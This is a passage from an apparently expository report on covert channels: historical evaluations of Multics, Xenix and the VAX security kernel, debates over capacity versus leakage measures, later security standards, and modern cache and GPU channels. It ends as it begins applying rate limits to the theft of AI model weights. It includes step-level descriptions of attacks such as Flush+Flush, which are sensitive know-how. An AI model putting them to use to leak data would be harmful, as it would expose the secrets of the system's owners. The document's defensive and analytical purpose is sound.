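- It does not check the time until the hundredth event, so a Trojan horse could send a 64-bit encryption key at full speed without a delay or an audit message.
- It counts each process separately. A Trojan horse running in the processes of five officers would have five allowances.
- A process that causes 90 events per second never triggers it. Loepere's rules called for removing, slowing or auditing a channel of that speed, so the limiter alone would not satisfy them at these settings.

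The evaluators did not say how many of the 37 channels relied on the limiter alone.

### The timing channels in Multics

Honeywell closed some of the timing channels, partly with the limiter, but did nothing specific about the scheduler or the system that moves pages between memory and disk. The evaluators accepted this because Multics programs have so little information about the physical machine that the usual timing channels would be very noisy and slow.

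They gave no figures for this judgement. Loepere was more cautious about the paging channel, in which a sender slows the system by causing many page faults. He agreed that it was noisy, but thought two programs could get a low but usable rate from it by running when the machine was quiet and using a good code. The evaluators did not list the four timing channels either, so it is unclear whether Honeywell considered competition for the memory units that all the processors shared. Digital's engineers later found that a channel of this kind was among the fastest on the VAX.

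### Secure Xenix and Trusted Xenix

IBM built Secure Xenix by adding mandatory controls to a version of UNIX for personal computers. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, later sold it as Trusted Xenix, which earned a B2 rating in the early 1990s.

Trusted Xenix's developers searched its source code for covert channels, instead of a specification or their own memories. Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran (1990) applied their source-code method to the kernel in *On the identification of covert storage channels in secure systems*. The work took two programmer-years, and a later tool automated much of it.

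Published sources describe this search in more detail than its results. The Center's handbook gives worked speeds for two channels. The inode table channel runs at 47.6 bits per second, and the upgraded directory channel has a corrected capacity of about 0.74 bits per second. The Center chose these channels to illustrate methods of calculation, so they may not be typical of the system or include its fastest channel.

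Both channels come from ordinary UNIX behaviour. Closing one would have broken existing programs, and closing the other would have wasted table space. Because UNIX compatibility was the main purpose of the product, auditing the channels was more attractive than closing them. Shieh and Gligor's audit tool ran on Secure Xenix from July 1989, before the system received its B2 rating.

### The VAX security kernel

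In the 1980s, Digital avoided many of these shared tables by building its VAX security kernel as a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX, at a single security level. If a program filled the process table, it filled only the table of its own virtual machine, so programs at other levels could not detect this.

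The design also let customers keep their existing operating systems and applications. The designers reported in 1991 that the kernel ran well enough for them to do much of its development inside its own virtual machines.

The virtual machines still shared the processors, caches, disks and memory bus, and Digital's engineers wrote about channels through this hardware. Paul Karger, one of the kernel's designers, described the disk-arm channel with John Wray. Hu worked on channels through the memory bus and the cache. The bus channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second, faster than any channel in the published Xenix examples. Millen later wrote that bus channels of thousands of bits per second were "nearly unavoidable". In Digital's own attack, fuzzy time cut the VAX bus channel to below 10 bits per second, though Trostle's model of a similar system predicted a channel of about 50 bits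 per second.

Digital cancelled the VAX security kernel in 1990, before selling it or completing an evaluation. Government evaluators issued no final report, so the kernel's channel figures come from its designers and from outside analysts who modelled its countermeasures.

### The four systems compared

| System | Class and date | How the search was done | Channels found | Fastest known rates | What the developers did |
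|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | A1, by 1985 | Flow analysis of a formal specification, then comparison with the code | 14 illegal flows, according to the Center's handbook | No figures | Had to justify each remaining channel for A1 |
| Multics | B2, 1986 | Brainstorming by developers | 37 storage, 4 timing | 10 storage channels over 100 bits per second before treatment | Closed, slowed, audited or documented 26 storage channels; ignored 11 |
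| Secure Xenix, later Trusted Xenix | B2, early 1990s | Analysis of source code, by hand and then with a tool | No total published in the handbook | 47.6 bits per second for the faster of two worked examples | Built a tool to audit storage channels |
| VAX security kernel | Designed for A1; cancelled in 1990 | Attack programs on the running system, for the bus channel | No total | Over 1,000 bits per second through the memory bus; under 10 in Hu's test of fuzzy time | Made clocks inaccurate |

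Resource exhaustion is the storage channel that recurs most clearly. Loepere called it by far the most common type, and Xenix had one in its inode table. The National Computer Security Center's appendix of further examples begins with table-space exhaustion. Its other storage examples are the attachment of a printer and a file system that an administrator cannot detach while it is busy. These two resemble the shared tape drives that Honeywell audited, because in each case one process can find out that another is using a resource.

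Most of the timing channels in that appendix also involve competition for shared equipment or memory, including disk scheduling, device controllers and the pool of memory pages. One uses the active segment table, a kind of table that Multics has for tracking the files in use. Programmers had built the tables and locks behind the storage channels and could often redesign them, but a kernel designer has much less control over how processors reach memory.

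None of these records shows a system with every known channel below 1 bit per second. Some Multics channels stayed between 1 and 10 bits per second, one of the two Xenix examples was well above the limit before treatment, and fuzzy time left Digital's bus channel above it too. The "high" mark of 100 bits per second was easier to meet. Honeywell planned to bring every storage channel below it, and Digital got the bus channel below it in the one attack it reported.

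The systems' countermeasures differed more in their drawbacks than in their results. The Multics limiter barely affected legitimate programs, while fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel took a measurable share of the processor and left every program without an accurate clock. For Trusted Xenix, compatibility mattered most. Multics also made work for administrators: if the system found a file after a crash whose damaged records might create a covert channel, it blocked access to the file until a security administrator repaired the records by hand. The Multics evaluation took three and a half years, but it covered every B2 requirement, not just covert channels.

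### How far the record can be trusted

The four systems are a small sample, and not a random one, because their developers had chosen to aim for a high rating. They are also not independent. Honeywell built two of them, and Virgil Gligor co-invented the method used on Xenix, was the main author of the Center's handbook, and appears in the acknowledgements of the Multics evaluation.

Developers also estimated or measured the speed of their own channels. They may have had an interest in low figures, though Honeywell assumed the fastest processors, which raised its estimates. Only the evaluators could examine the developers' evidence. Honeywell's analysis was proprietary, and the evaluators spent one page of their report on the covert channel requirement. They wrote there that the Center made its final reports public, but the government restricted this one to its own agencies and contractors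 until 2015.

The rates also apply to old machines. A Multics channel that needed 50 milliseconds per bit because the processor was slow might run many times faster today, while one that waited for an operator to mount a tape would hardly change. The count of ten "large" channels is therefore a poor guide to how many there would be if the same design ran on modern hardware.

These evaluations also do not show whether spies ever used such channels. Millen recalls that the question went unanswered for years because the subject was so sensitive. At a workshop in the 1990s, somebody asked whether any malicious party had tried to exploit a covert channel, and Bob Morris, who had been the Center's chief scientist, answered "Yes". Millen gives no details. Doubt was reasonable because a Trojan horse has to find the right data, encode it and send it slowly to a receiver running at a lower security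 level, all without setting off an alarm.

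## Short secrets and the case against judging by bit rate alone

A slow covert channel is a poor way to steal an archive, but a password or a typical encryption key is at most a few hundred bits long. Critics of bit-rate limits start from this difference, and their argument has four steps:

1. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate it can sustain over an unlimited time.
2. The harm from a leak depends on the message: how long it is, when it arrives and how much of it is correct.
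3. A channel with a low long-run rate can still deliver a short, damaging message in time.
4. So a limit on capacity does not limit the harm.

Step 1 is the definition of capacity. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which can be true either because a slow channel has plenty of time to leak or because a channel leaks quickly at first and slows down later.

### Satellite images and a session key

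Two imaginary systems that the National Computer Security Center compared in its handbook support step 2. One holds 10,000 satellite images. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would let a spy take up to 18 of them in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The Center called this threat negligible. It thought the limit below which a channel can be ignored on such a system could be 10,000 bits per second or higher. The Orange Book called a rate one hundredth of that "high".

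Even a channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks the 64-bit session key in minutes. For this key, the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the leak would take nearly nine hours, slightly longer than the session. The two limits differ by a factor of five million, entirely because the systems store different data.

Both limits are less safe than they look. The calculation for the images is based on all of them being equally valuable, but a spy who wants one particular image needs only 200 seconds to get it. The Center recognized part of this problem when it noted that information about where the images came from might be more highly classified and need separate handling by trusted software.

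The limit for the key assumes that an attacker needs all 64 bits. After four hours at 0.002 bits per second, the receiver has about 29 of them, and a computer testing a billion keys per second would find the rest in about half a minute. The limit also assumes that the key is worthless once the session ends, but anyone who recorded the session's encrypted traffic could still use the key to decrypt it the next day.

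### Channels with zero capacity

Moskowitz and Kang showed in 1994 that a channel can leak even if its capacity is zero. In their example, the sender can transmit either of two symbols without error, but each use of the channel takes twice as long as the one before. The first bit takes 1 tick, the next takes 2, then 4, then 8. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, so the average rate is *n*/(2^*n* − 1) bits per tick, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The capacity is therefore zero, yet the sender can deliver any 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks.

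How much this matters depends on the length of the message. If a tick is one millisecond, the times are as follows.

| Message | Bits | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 millisecond |
| A four-digit PIN | 14 | 16 seconds |
| The identity of one person among a billion | 30 | 12 days |
| An arbitrary 40-bit message | 40 | 35 years |
| A 64-bit key | 64 | 585 million years |

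Their other example is a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero. It could leak a whole 64-bit key, or enough of a 128-bit key for an attacker to guess the remaining 28 bits.

Both channels change as the programs use them. If every use of a channel works the same way and doesn't depend on earlier uses, zero capacity means that what the receiver observes doesn't depend on what the sender does, so nothing leaks. Such a channel with a capacity of *C* bits per second can pass no more than about *C* × *T* bits of information in *T* seconds. The concern raised by the zero-capacity examples is therefore with channels that start fast. Real systems can have these, such as the transient channels described earlier that use up a supply of identifiers. If restarting the machine renews the supply, the attacker can repeat the leak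 after every restart.

### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang concluded that capacity is a suitable measure for long files sent over a long time, but not for a short and very sensitive message. They proposed the small message criterion, a guideline that states what a system's owner will tolerate in terms of three quantities:

- **Length:** how many bits the covert message contains.
- **Time:** how long it takes to arrive. A 10-bit message that takes a week may matter much less than one that takes a second.
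- **Fidelity:** what percentage accuracy the message arrives with. Below some level, a garbled message may no longer be a threat.

They wanted evaluators to use the criterion together with capacity. The owner could tighten the criterion as the data became more sensitive, for instance by distinguishing "High" from "Very High". The idea was not entirely new, and they credited Robert Morris, who had raised it at meetings, and Todd Wittbold.

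The 1994 paper gives no figures for the criterion and no procedure for testing a system against it. It also does not use the criterion in its worked example, the database described earlier in which a Trojan horse signals by voting to commit or abort a low user's update.

When a Trojan horse sends a one-bit message while 13 other users each abort 30% of the time, the capacity is only 0.005 bits per attempt. If the Trojan horse commits to send a 0, the low user's update succeeds about once in 103 attempts. If it aborts to send a 1, the update never succeeds. The low user therefore keeps trying and reads a single success as a 0. If the message is 0, the chance of at least one success reaches 99% after about 473 attempts. An honest update takes 211 attempts on average at this noise level, so the message leaks in the time of two or three honest updates.

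### Applying the criterion to a 256-bit key

Suppose an organisation protects its files with a 256-bit key that it changes every 90 days. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks this key in 43 minutes. Over the 90 days it could send the key about 3,000 times.

To set the length, the organisation has to decide how much of the key an attacker could learn without being able to guess the rest. If 128 unknown bits are enough to defeat an exhaustive search, up to 128 bits of a 256-bit key may leak. Over 90 days, that is one bit every 17 hours, about 6,000 times slower than 0.1 bits per second. This limit applies to all the channels in the system combined.

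The period may need to be longer than 90 days. If old files stay encrypted under the old key and the Trojan horse can still read that key, it can keep sending the key after the change. The period then has to last as long as the files remain sensitive.

A covert channel can compromise a key even if it rarely delivers every bit correctly. Suppose each bit of a 256-bit key independently has a 99% chance of arriving correctly. The chance that all 256 are right is only about 8%, but an attacker with some data encrypted under the key can test guesses against it. About 178 million keys differ from the received one in at most four places, and the true key is among them 88% of the time. A criterion that required the whole message to arrive intact would miss most of this leak.

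If each bit were right only 75% of the time, a single copy would be of little use. About 208 of the 256 bits of uncertainty about the key would remain, and the chance that the receiver had the whole key right would be about 1 in 2^106. But the sender could transmit the key repeatedly, and each copy would reduce the errors. So the organisation would have to set its accuracy limit for everything the receiver could collect over the whole period.

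### Fixed and continuous sources

In 2002 Ira Moskowitz, LiWu Chang and Richard Newman published "Capacity Is the Wrong Paradigm". Despite its broad title, the paper is mostly about steganography, such as hiding messages in pictures. They proposed replacing capacity with "capability", which combines how much data a method can hide, how easily someone can detect the data, and how well it survives changes to the picture. A hidden message is useless to its sender if an observer notices it, however much data it holds.

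Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, applied a similar objection to covert channels in general. They distinguished fixed-source systems, which are compromised if a channel can pass a small, fixed amount of information, from continuous-source systems, which are compromised if a channel can pass information at a high enough rate for as long as it operates. The key generator in the Center's example is a fixed source. A live video feed from a guarded building would be a continuous source, since an intruder would need a steady flow of pictures to follow events inside.

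A limit in bits per second suits the video feed. For the key, the relevant measure is how much leaks before the key stops mattering or someone stops the leak. Carrara and Adams proposed measuring channels by "steganographic capacity" instead of Shannon capacity, particularly for fixed sources. In steganography, that term generally means how much a sender can hide without detection.

The division applies more to how a system is used than to the system itself. A computer that processes video may also hold the key that encrypts it, so its owner would have to apply both tests. Measuring by detection also assumes that somebody is watching for the signal, so it sets no useful limit on the total leaked through channels that nobody can practically audit, such as those through the memory bus.

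### Measuring leaks by guesses

Capacity is based on Shannon's entropy. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) cites Cachin's interpretation of entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions an attacker needs to learn a secret. But an attacker at a login screen cannot ask such questions, and may have only one guess at the password.

In 2009 Geoffrey Smith proposed measuring a leak by how much it improves a single guess. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability that an attacker guesses it in one try. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability gives the min-entropy. Min-entropy leakage is the fall in min-entropy after the attacker observes the system:

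leakage = log₂ (vulnerability afterwards / vulnerability before).

The definition assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows how likely each secret is and how the system works. *Low-Complexity Dynamic Directional Modulation* (2023), which applies the measure to eavesdropping on radio signals, states this assumption explicitly.

Smith's example compares two programs that handle a random 64-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives this program's Shannon leakage as 8.17 bits. The second program always prints the last nine bits of the secret.

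| | Prints the whole secret one time in eight | Always prints the last nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret beforehand | 1 in 2^64 | 1 in 2^64 |
| Chance of guessing it afterwards | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^55 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

By Shannon's measure, the program that prints nine bits is slightly worse, but anyone protecting a key would prefer it to the program that gives away the whole key one time in eight. Shannon's measure is an average, which hides this kind of leak because the many harmless runs offset the few disastrous ones.

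Min-entropy leakage can also be zero when Shannon leakage is not. Suppose a secret is A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. A system prints *x* if the secret is B, *y* if it is C, and either letter at random if it is A. The best single guess is A, which is right half the time with or without the output, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But the output always rules out either B or C, so the Shannon leakage is half a bit. An attacker allowed two guesses has a 75% chance of success without the output and is certain to succeed with it.

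*Generalised Entropies and Metric-Invariant Optimal Countermeasures for Information Leakage under Symmetric Constraints* (2018) analyses a larger case with 30 secrets of unequal probability, the most likely of which has a chance of 30 in 465. A well-designed system can reduce the min-entropy leakage to zero even if each output rules out 14 of the 30 secrets, whereas Shannon leakage falls to zero only if no output rules out any of them.

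Later measures allow for other kinds of attacker:

- **Guesswork** is the expected number of guesses needed to find the secret, which suits attackers who can keep trying.
- **g-leakage** lets the analyst specify what each guess is worth to the attacker, so that a nearly correct guess can count for something.
- **Additive leakage** takes the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, as *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) explains. Learning nine bits of a 64-bit secret multiplies the chance of a correct guess by 512, but adds almost nothing to it.
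- **Maximal leakage**, from *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018), covers an attacker who wants to guess any function of the data, such as one password in a file. It depends on which data values are possible, but not on how likely each one is.

*Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) combines two of these ideas by measuring the number of guesses an attacker needs to find some function of the data. It also considers attackers who cannot remember their earlier guesses.

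Maximal leakage is never less than capacity when every input is possible, and can be greater. For example, a channel that carries one bit per use and flips it a quarter of the time has a capacity of 0.19 bits per use. But it raises the receiver's chance of guessing a random bit from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5, so its maximal leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Capacity is lower because it counts only what a code can deliver reliably, whereas a guess can be useful even if it is only probably right.

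*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, by Proctor and Neumann, describes a channel that carries one unreliable bit every thousand seconds. Its capacity is less than 0.0002 bits per second, over 500 times below the lowest Orange Book figure. After 17 minutes, a spy using it to answer a yes-or-no question has a 75% chance of having the right answer. By asking repeatedly and accepting the more frequent answer, the spy can be 99% sure after about five hours.

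### The case for keeping capacity

Capacity still works well for long files, so Moskowitz and Kang kept it as part of their test. At 1 bit per second, the Center's full collection of satellite images would take about 660 years to leak. An accreditor can rely on that figure without predicting which code the spy will use, provided the channel cannot start much faster than its long-run rate.

Another defence of capacity is that it helps identify covert channels. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) defines a covert flow between two users partly by whether they can create a channel with positive capacity while everything looks the same to everyone else. The paper notes that each use of such a channel may take a different length of time, but that positive capacity still means a positive bit rate. Positive capacity proves that information can pass, but zero capacity does not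 prove that none can, unless the channel behaves the same way every time.

Capacity is also practical to calculate, at least for simple channels. Millen's method needs only four timings for most storage channels, and an evaluator can apply it without knowing what the computer will store. Min-entropy leakage depends on how likely each secret is. Maximal leakage can be calculated without those probabilities, and for a channel with known error rates it is even easier to compute than capacity. But some channels, such as the bus channel under fuzzy time, are hard to analyse exactly by any measure.

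Shannon's measure also has mathematical advantages. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) compares it with measures based on guessing and identifies formal properties that only Shannon's has. One practical advantage is that separate leaks are easy to add up. In the example with secrets A, B and C, suppose the system prints a second letter for the same secret, making a fresh random choice if the secret is A. By Shannon's measure, each letter leaks half a bit and the two together leak 0.81 bits, less than their sum. By min-entropy, each letter alone leaks nothing, but the pair raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 75%. An accreditor who added up the min-entropy leakages would get zero and wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

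The most serious difficulty with the newer tests is choosing their numbers. The small message criterion needs a message length, a time and an accuracy for each kind of secret, and a mistake in any of them can do as much damage as a badly chosen bit rate. Moskowitz and Kang left these choices to whoever applies the test. In practice accreditors would make them, as the Center had already proposed for the limits in bits per second.

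Proctor and Neumann thought that most installations should not tolerate any covert channel, so they would have no bit-rate limits to choose. They doubted that many security officers worry about how quickly data leaks instead of whether it leaks. They suspected that designers who accepted slow channels were assuming that a spy would rather bribe or blackmail someone with a clearance than wait hours or days for an answer.

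They did accept slow channels if all the data was tactical and would stop being secret before it could leak, or if the owner could put a price on the data and a Trojan horse would cost more than the data it could steal was worth. But they thought that pricing national security data was foolish and perhaps illegal. They also wrote that if leaking the answer to one crucial yes-or-no question would compromise a system, every channel must be extremely slow unless that answer needs to stay secret for only a split second.

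## What replaced the Orange Book's limits

The National Computer Security Center wanted accreditors to choose the bit-rate limits. Later standards mostly leave the choice to whoever writes the requirements for a product or system. Some also make the search for covert channels optional.

### Europe's criteria

In 1991 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published ITSEC, a joint set of criteria for evaluating computer products. An Orange Book class fixed both a product's security features and the amount of checking, but ITSEC separated the two. The sponsor of an evaluation, usually the manufacturer, wrote a security target, which listed the product's security functions and the threats they should counter. Evaluators checked the product against this target and rated their confidence in it from E0 to E6.

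The *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991) judge covert channels against the product's security target. If the target does not require confidentiality, covert channels are irrelevant and cannot cause the product to fail. If it does, it may also state the highest acceptable bandwidths. When a channel exceeds them, or the target states none, the evaluator must decide whether the channel makes the product unsuitable. A product that still has an exploitable vulnerability at the end of the evaluation is rated E0, for inadequate assurance.

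Sponsors could also use ready-made lists of functions, two of which, F-B2 and F-B3, came from the Orange Book. A product claiming F-B2 must have no known storage channel with an "unacceptably high" maximum bandwidth, and F-B3 extends the rule to timing channels. Both refer to the Orange Book's guideline for what counts as acceptable.

This was stricter than the Orange Book, which only advised developers to avoid leaving fast channels in their systems. Under F-B2, a known fast storage channel should have been a reason to fail the product. The evaluator still had some discretion, because ITSEC cited the three figures only as guidance.

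### The Common Criteria and their blank

In the 1990s the American, Canadian and European authorities merged their schemes into an international standard, the Common Criteria. The US Department of Defense cancelled the Orange Book in 2002. The new standard kept the security target and added the protection profile, a reusable set of requirements that a buyer, such as a government agency, can write for one type of product. Its seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly evaluators check a product.

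The last edition of the second version, Common Criteria (2005), has a family of requirements called AVA_CCA for covert channel analysis, with three grades of search:

| Grade | The developer's search | Levels that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_CCA.1 | Informal | EAL5 |
| AVA_CCA.2 | Systematic, meaning structured and repeatable | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| AVA_CCA.3 | Exhaustive, with evidence that the plan covers every possible way of looking | None |

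At every grade, the developer had to estimate the capacity of each channel found, describe the worst way to exploit it, and state assumptions such as processor speed and cache size. The evaluator then tested a selection of the results. The requirements covered timing channels from the lowest grade, while the Orange Book left them out at B2. But informal engineering measurements and tests were enough even at EAL7, although class A1 had required formal methods.

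AVA_CCA applied only if the security target included a policy controlling the flow of information, so a product without one could reach EAL7 with no covert channel analysis. It also started at EAL5, so manufacturers who stopped at EAL4 did not have to look for covert channels. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level at which adapting an existing product line is likely to make economic sense.

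AVA_CCA contained no bit rate. The place for one is among the functional requirements, which describe what a product must do. Part 2 of the current edition, Common Criteria (2022), still has four that deal with "illicit information flows":

- **FDP_IFF.3** limits the capacity of stated types of illicit flow to a "maximum capacity".
- **FDP_IFF.4** does the same, and also prevents other stated types completely.
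- **FDP_IFF.5** allows no illicit flows that get around a named policy.
- **FDP_IFF.6** monitors stated types of flow when they exceed a "maximum capacity".

The author of the security target or protection profile fills in the maximum capacity. Writing 1 bit per second in FDP_IFF.3 and 0.1 in FDP_IFF.6 would come close to the Orange Book's guideline, while the requirements for the Center's satellite image system could allow 10,000 bits per second. The standard does not specify a unit either, so an author could perhaps limit the total instead, for example to 128 bits in 90 days for the encryption key from the previous section.

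Under version 2, the evaluator had to confirm that the covert channel analysis showed the product meeting its functional requirements. If the author had written 10 bits per second in FDP_IFF.3, a channel of 12 bits per second clearly failed. If the author had left out all four requirements, the evaluator had an estimate but no limit to compare it with. An evaluator might still have argued that a fast channel defeated the product's flow policy, but version 2, unlike ITSEC, did not explicitly instruct evaluators to decide the matter.

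### The search disappears

In July 2005 the sponsoring governments released a draft of version 3.0, Common Criteria (2005), for public comment. The chapter on vulnerability assessment had been reduced to a single family, a general vulnerability analysis called AVA_VAN, and AVA_CCA was gone. One aim of the revision, according to the foreword, was to remove activities that "contributed little to the final assurance of a product". The foreword does not mention covert channels, so it is only an inference that the editors counted AVA_CCA among those activities. Common Criteria (2012), a revision of version 3.1, repeats the aim.

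AVA_CCA required the developer, who knows the code, to search for covert channels and record their speeds. AVA_VAN instead has the evaluator look for weaknesses of every kind and judge whether an attacker of a given ability could exploit them. The evaluator can still treat a covert channel as a vulnerability, but nobody is separately required to list the channels or estimate their capacity.

Evaluators also had little guidance for the hardest cases. In January 2013 Sweden's certification body, CSEC, reported in *Scheme Note 11* that the common evaluation manual contained no method for AVA_VAN.5, the top grade of vulnerability analysis, which EAL6 and EAL7 require. The text for that grade differed from the text for the grade below only in the strength of the attacker. CSEC therefore had to write its own guidelines, and two national schemes could reasonably have differed on how thoroughly to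 search for covert channels.

The 2022 edition did not bring the family back. Its editors still maintain it, and the list of corrections, Common Criteria (2025), has entries dated October 2025. An author today can state a maximum capacity in FDP_IFF.3 but must write an additional requirement to make the developer search for channels in the old way. The rules allow such "extended" requirements.

### The separation kernel profile

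In June 2007 the US National Security Agency's Information Assurance Directorate published a protection profile for separation kernels. These are small operating system cores that, like seL4, divide one computer into partitions and control which of them may communicate. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber security robustness of an embedded computing system with trusted computing measures* calls this profile the only government-defined operating system profile for "high robustness", meaning protection against attackers as capable as nation states. The profile set its assurance level at EAL6, for which version 2 of the Common Criteria called for a systematic search for covert channels.

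The standard's own requirements were not enough for this purpose. Nguyen, Levin and Irvine explain in *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* that the profile needed explicit changes to several of them. Nguyen, Irvine and colleagues (2007) add in *Assurance Considerations for a Highly Robust TOE* that the profile also introduced new requirements, some of them for the hardware under the kernel. The hardware matters for covert channels because a kernel cannot close a channel in hardware that nobody has examined.

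Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B operating system completed the evaluation in 2008. According to the vendor's own *Security-Critical Overview*, it was the first and only operating system certified against the profile. The evaluation used a board with a single-core processor, the PowerPC 750CXe, so the certificate does not cover channels between cores.

In *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, Levin, Nguyen and colleagues discuss errors found in the profile after its publication. The profile was archived in September 2011, according to the sec-certs listing *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*. The directorate explained that conformance alone did not give enough confidence that a larger system built around the kernel would protect national security information. Evaluators in the Orange Book period had made the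 same distinction between a rated product and an approved site.

### The current US control

US federal agencies choose protections for their systems from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53. Control SC-31 is covert channel analysis. As reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, it has two parts: the organisation identifies the communications that could serve as covert storage or timing channels, then estimates their maximum bandwidth. It can add three enhancements:

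1. Test some of the channels to find out which are exploitable.
2. Reduce the maximum bandwidth of storage channels, timing channels or both to "organization-defined values".
3. Measure the bandwidth of a chosen subset of channels in the system's operational environment.

The organisation that runs the system therefore chooses the limit. NIST suggests no value.

The third enhancement exists because a channel may run at a very different speed on a working system than in the developer's laboratory. In the previous revision of the control, reproduced by STIG Viewer, NIST explains that measurements in operation help an organisation judge how much can leak before the leak harms its work. This is close to the small message criterion, which also starts from an amount of information instead of a rate. NIST adds that developers are in the best position to reduce a channel's bandwidth.

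SC-31 is optional in practice. NIST groups its controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact, which agencies use as starting points. SC-31 is in none of them, according to CSF Tools, so an agency applies it only if it decides that its system needs it. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* gives NIST's examples of suitable systems, including multilevel systems and those that hold export-controlled data while connected to outside networks.

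### Countries that kept the analysis

China's national criteria, GB 17859 of 1999, define five levels that closely follow the Orange Book's classes from C1 to B3. At level 4, developers must search thoroughly for covert storage channels and determine the maximum bandwidth of each by measurement or engineering estimate, a requirement worded almost the same as B2's. Level 5 extends the search to covert channels in general. The criteria require searching and measuring but omit the Orange Book's three bandwidth figures.

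Russia's 2008 standard GOST R 53113.1 classifies covert channels by the size of the items they can pass while those items are still useful. A low-capacity channel can pass a small, valuable item such as a password or cryptographic key, and a high-capacity channel can pass larger items such as documents, images and databases. The standard counts even low-capacity channels as threats, unlike a fixed threshold of 0.1 bits per second.

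### Channels on modern hardware

In May 2005, two months before the draft that dropped AVA_CCA, Colin Percival showed that two programs sharing a Pentium 4 processor could signal through its smallest cache at about 400 kilobytes (3.2 million bits) per second. The bus channel that had worried Digital's engineers carried a few thousand bits per second.

Modern processors allow such rates because their cores share large caches and any program can read an accurate cycle counter. Flush+Flush, a channel that Daniel Gruss and colleagues published in 2016, works between two cores of an Intel processor. The sender and receiver both need read access to the same memory, such as a page of a shared library.

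1. To send a 1, the sender reads an agreed address, which brings its contents into the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing.
2. The receiver executes an instruction that removes that address from the cache, and times it. The instruction takes slightly longer if the contents were there.
3. The removal also leaves the cache ready for the next bit.

Researchers have more recently found channels in accelerators and memory. In 2025 Yicheng Zhang and colleagues built one over NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). One program floods the link and another times its own transfers, as in the old bus channel. Also in 2025, F. Nisa Bostancı and colleagues showed that defences against Rowhammer can open a channel, as clearing the cache at every switch did. Rowhammer is an attack that corrupts memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. The defences pause memory when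 a row has been busy, so a sender can cause a pause and a receiver can notice the delay.

| Channel | Machine | Rate, bits per second | Errors | Compared with 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flush+Flush (2016) | Two cores of an Intel processor | About 4 million | 0.84% of bits | 40,000 times |
| NVLink contention (2025) | Two Nvidia GPUs | Over 70,000 | 4.78% of bits | 700 times |
| Rowhammer defences (2025) | Simulated computer with two kinds of defence | 39,000 and 48,700 | Already deducted, since these are capacities | 390 and 487 times |

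In 2023 Sankha Baran Dutta and colleagues reported a faster channel than these, which carried 3.95 megabytes, or about 32 million bits, per second between two GPUs in an Nvidia DGX machine through the cache of one of them.

If errors affect 0s and 1s equally and at random, the Flush+Flush channel still has a capacity of about 3.7 million bits per second and the NVLink channel about 50,000. One of the Center's satellite images would take nearly six hours to leak at the Orange Book's "high" mark, but a little over half a second through Flush+Flush. Even a hundredfold cut, about what fuzzy time achieved on the VAX, would leave Flush+Flush with about 37,000 bits per second.

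The researchers measured cooperating programs under favourable conditions, so a busy shared machine would probably give lower rates. However, the Center told evaluators to assume favourable conditions. Owners can remove some of the channels, for instance by not sharing memory between customers or by giving each customer whole GPUs.

### Tailoring or loss

The standards arguably became more sensible. The Center had already conceded in 1993 that no specific policy justified its two limits, and Multics earned B2 without meeting the guideline. The highest figure was based on the speed of a common terminal, which is no longer relevant. If it were based on an office connection of 100 million bits per second instead, Flush+Flush would count as a slow channel. The original figures would also be impractical as a requirement, since a buyer who insisted on a limit of 1 bit per second for every channel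 would have to reject most computers on which strangers share a processor. Letting each author choose a value avoids both problems.

The other reading is that the new standards removed a default without replacing it. An agency that does not think of covert channels will not select SC-31, and a manufacturer that leaves FDP_IFF.3 out of its security target has no limit to meet. With the Orange Book's figures, a developer with no view of its own at least knew that 5,000 bits per second was too fast, and buyers could compare two products against the same limits.

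Under SC-31, the organisation that would suffer the leak sets the limit, which is close to what the Center proposed for accreditors. Under the Common Criteria, the company selling the product may set it, unless a buyer has already written a protection profile. The case for tailoring the limit is strong when the organisation at risk sets it and weak when the seller does.

Losing the required search for covert channels seems more serious than losing the bit-rate limits. An accreditor can choose a limit for a given secret but cannot apply it without knowing how fast the product leaks. GB 17859 still requires developers to estimate that rate at its two highest levels. An American agency that selects SC-31 for a product evaluated under the current Common Criteria may have to make the estimate itself, without the developer's source code and design knowledge.

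## Rate limits applied to AI model weights

The owner of a modern shared machine cannot expect to keep every covert channel below 1 bit per second. This may not matter much for the weights of a large AI model, because a thief who wants to run the model has to get most of a very large file out. The time this takes is the file's size divided by the total rate at which data can leave.

### Size divided by rate

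The file size is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the storage each one takes. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits.

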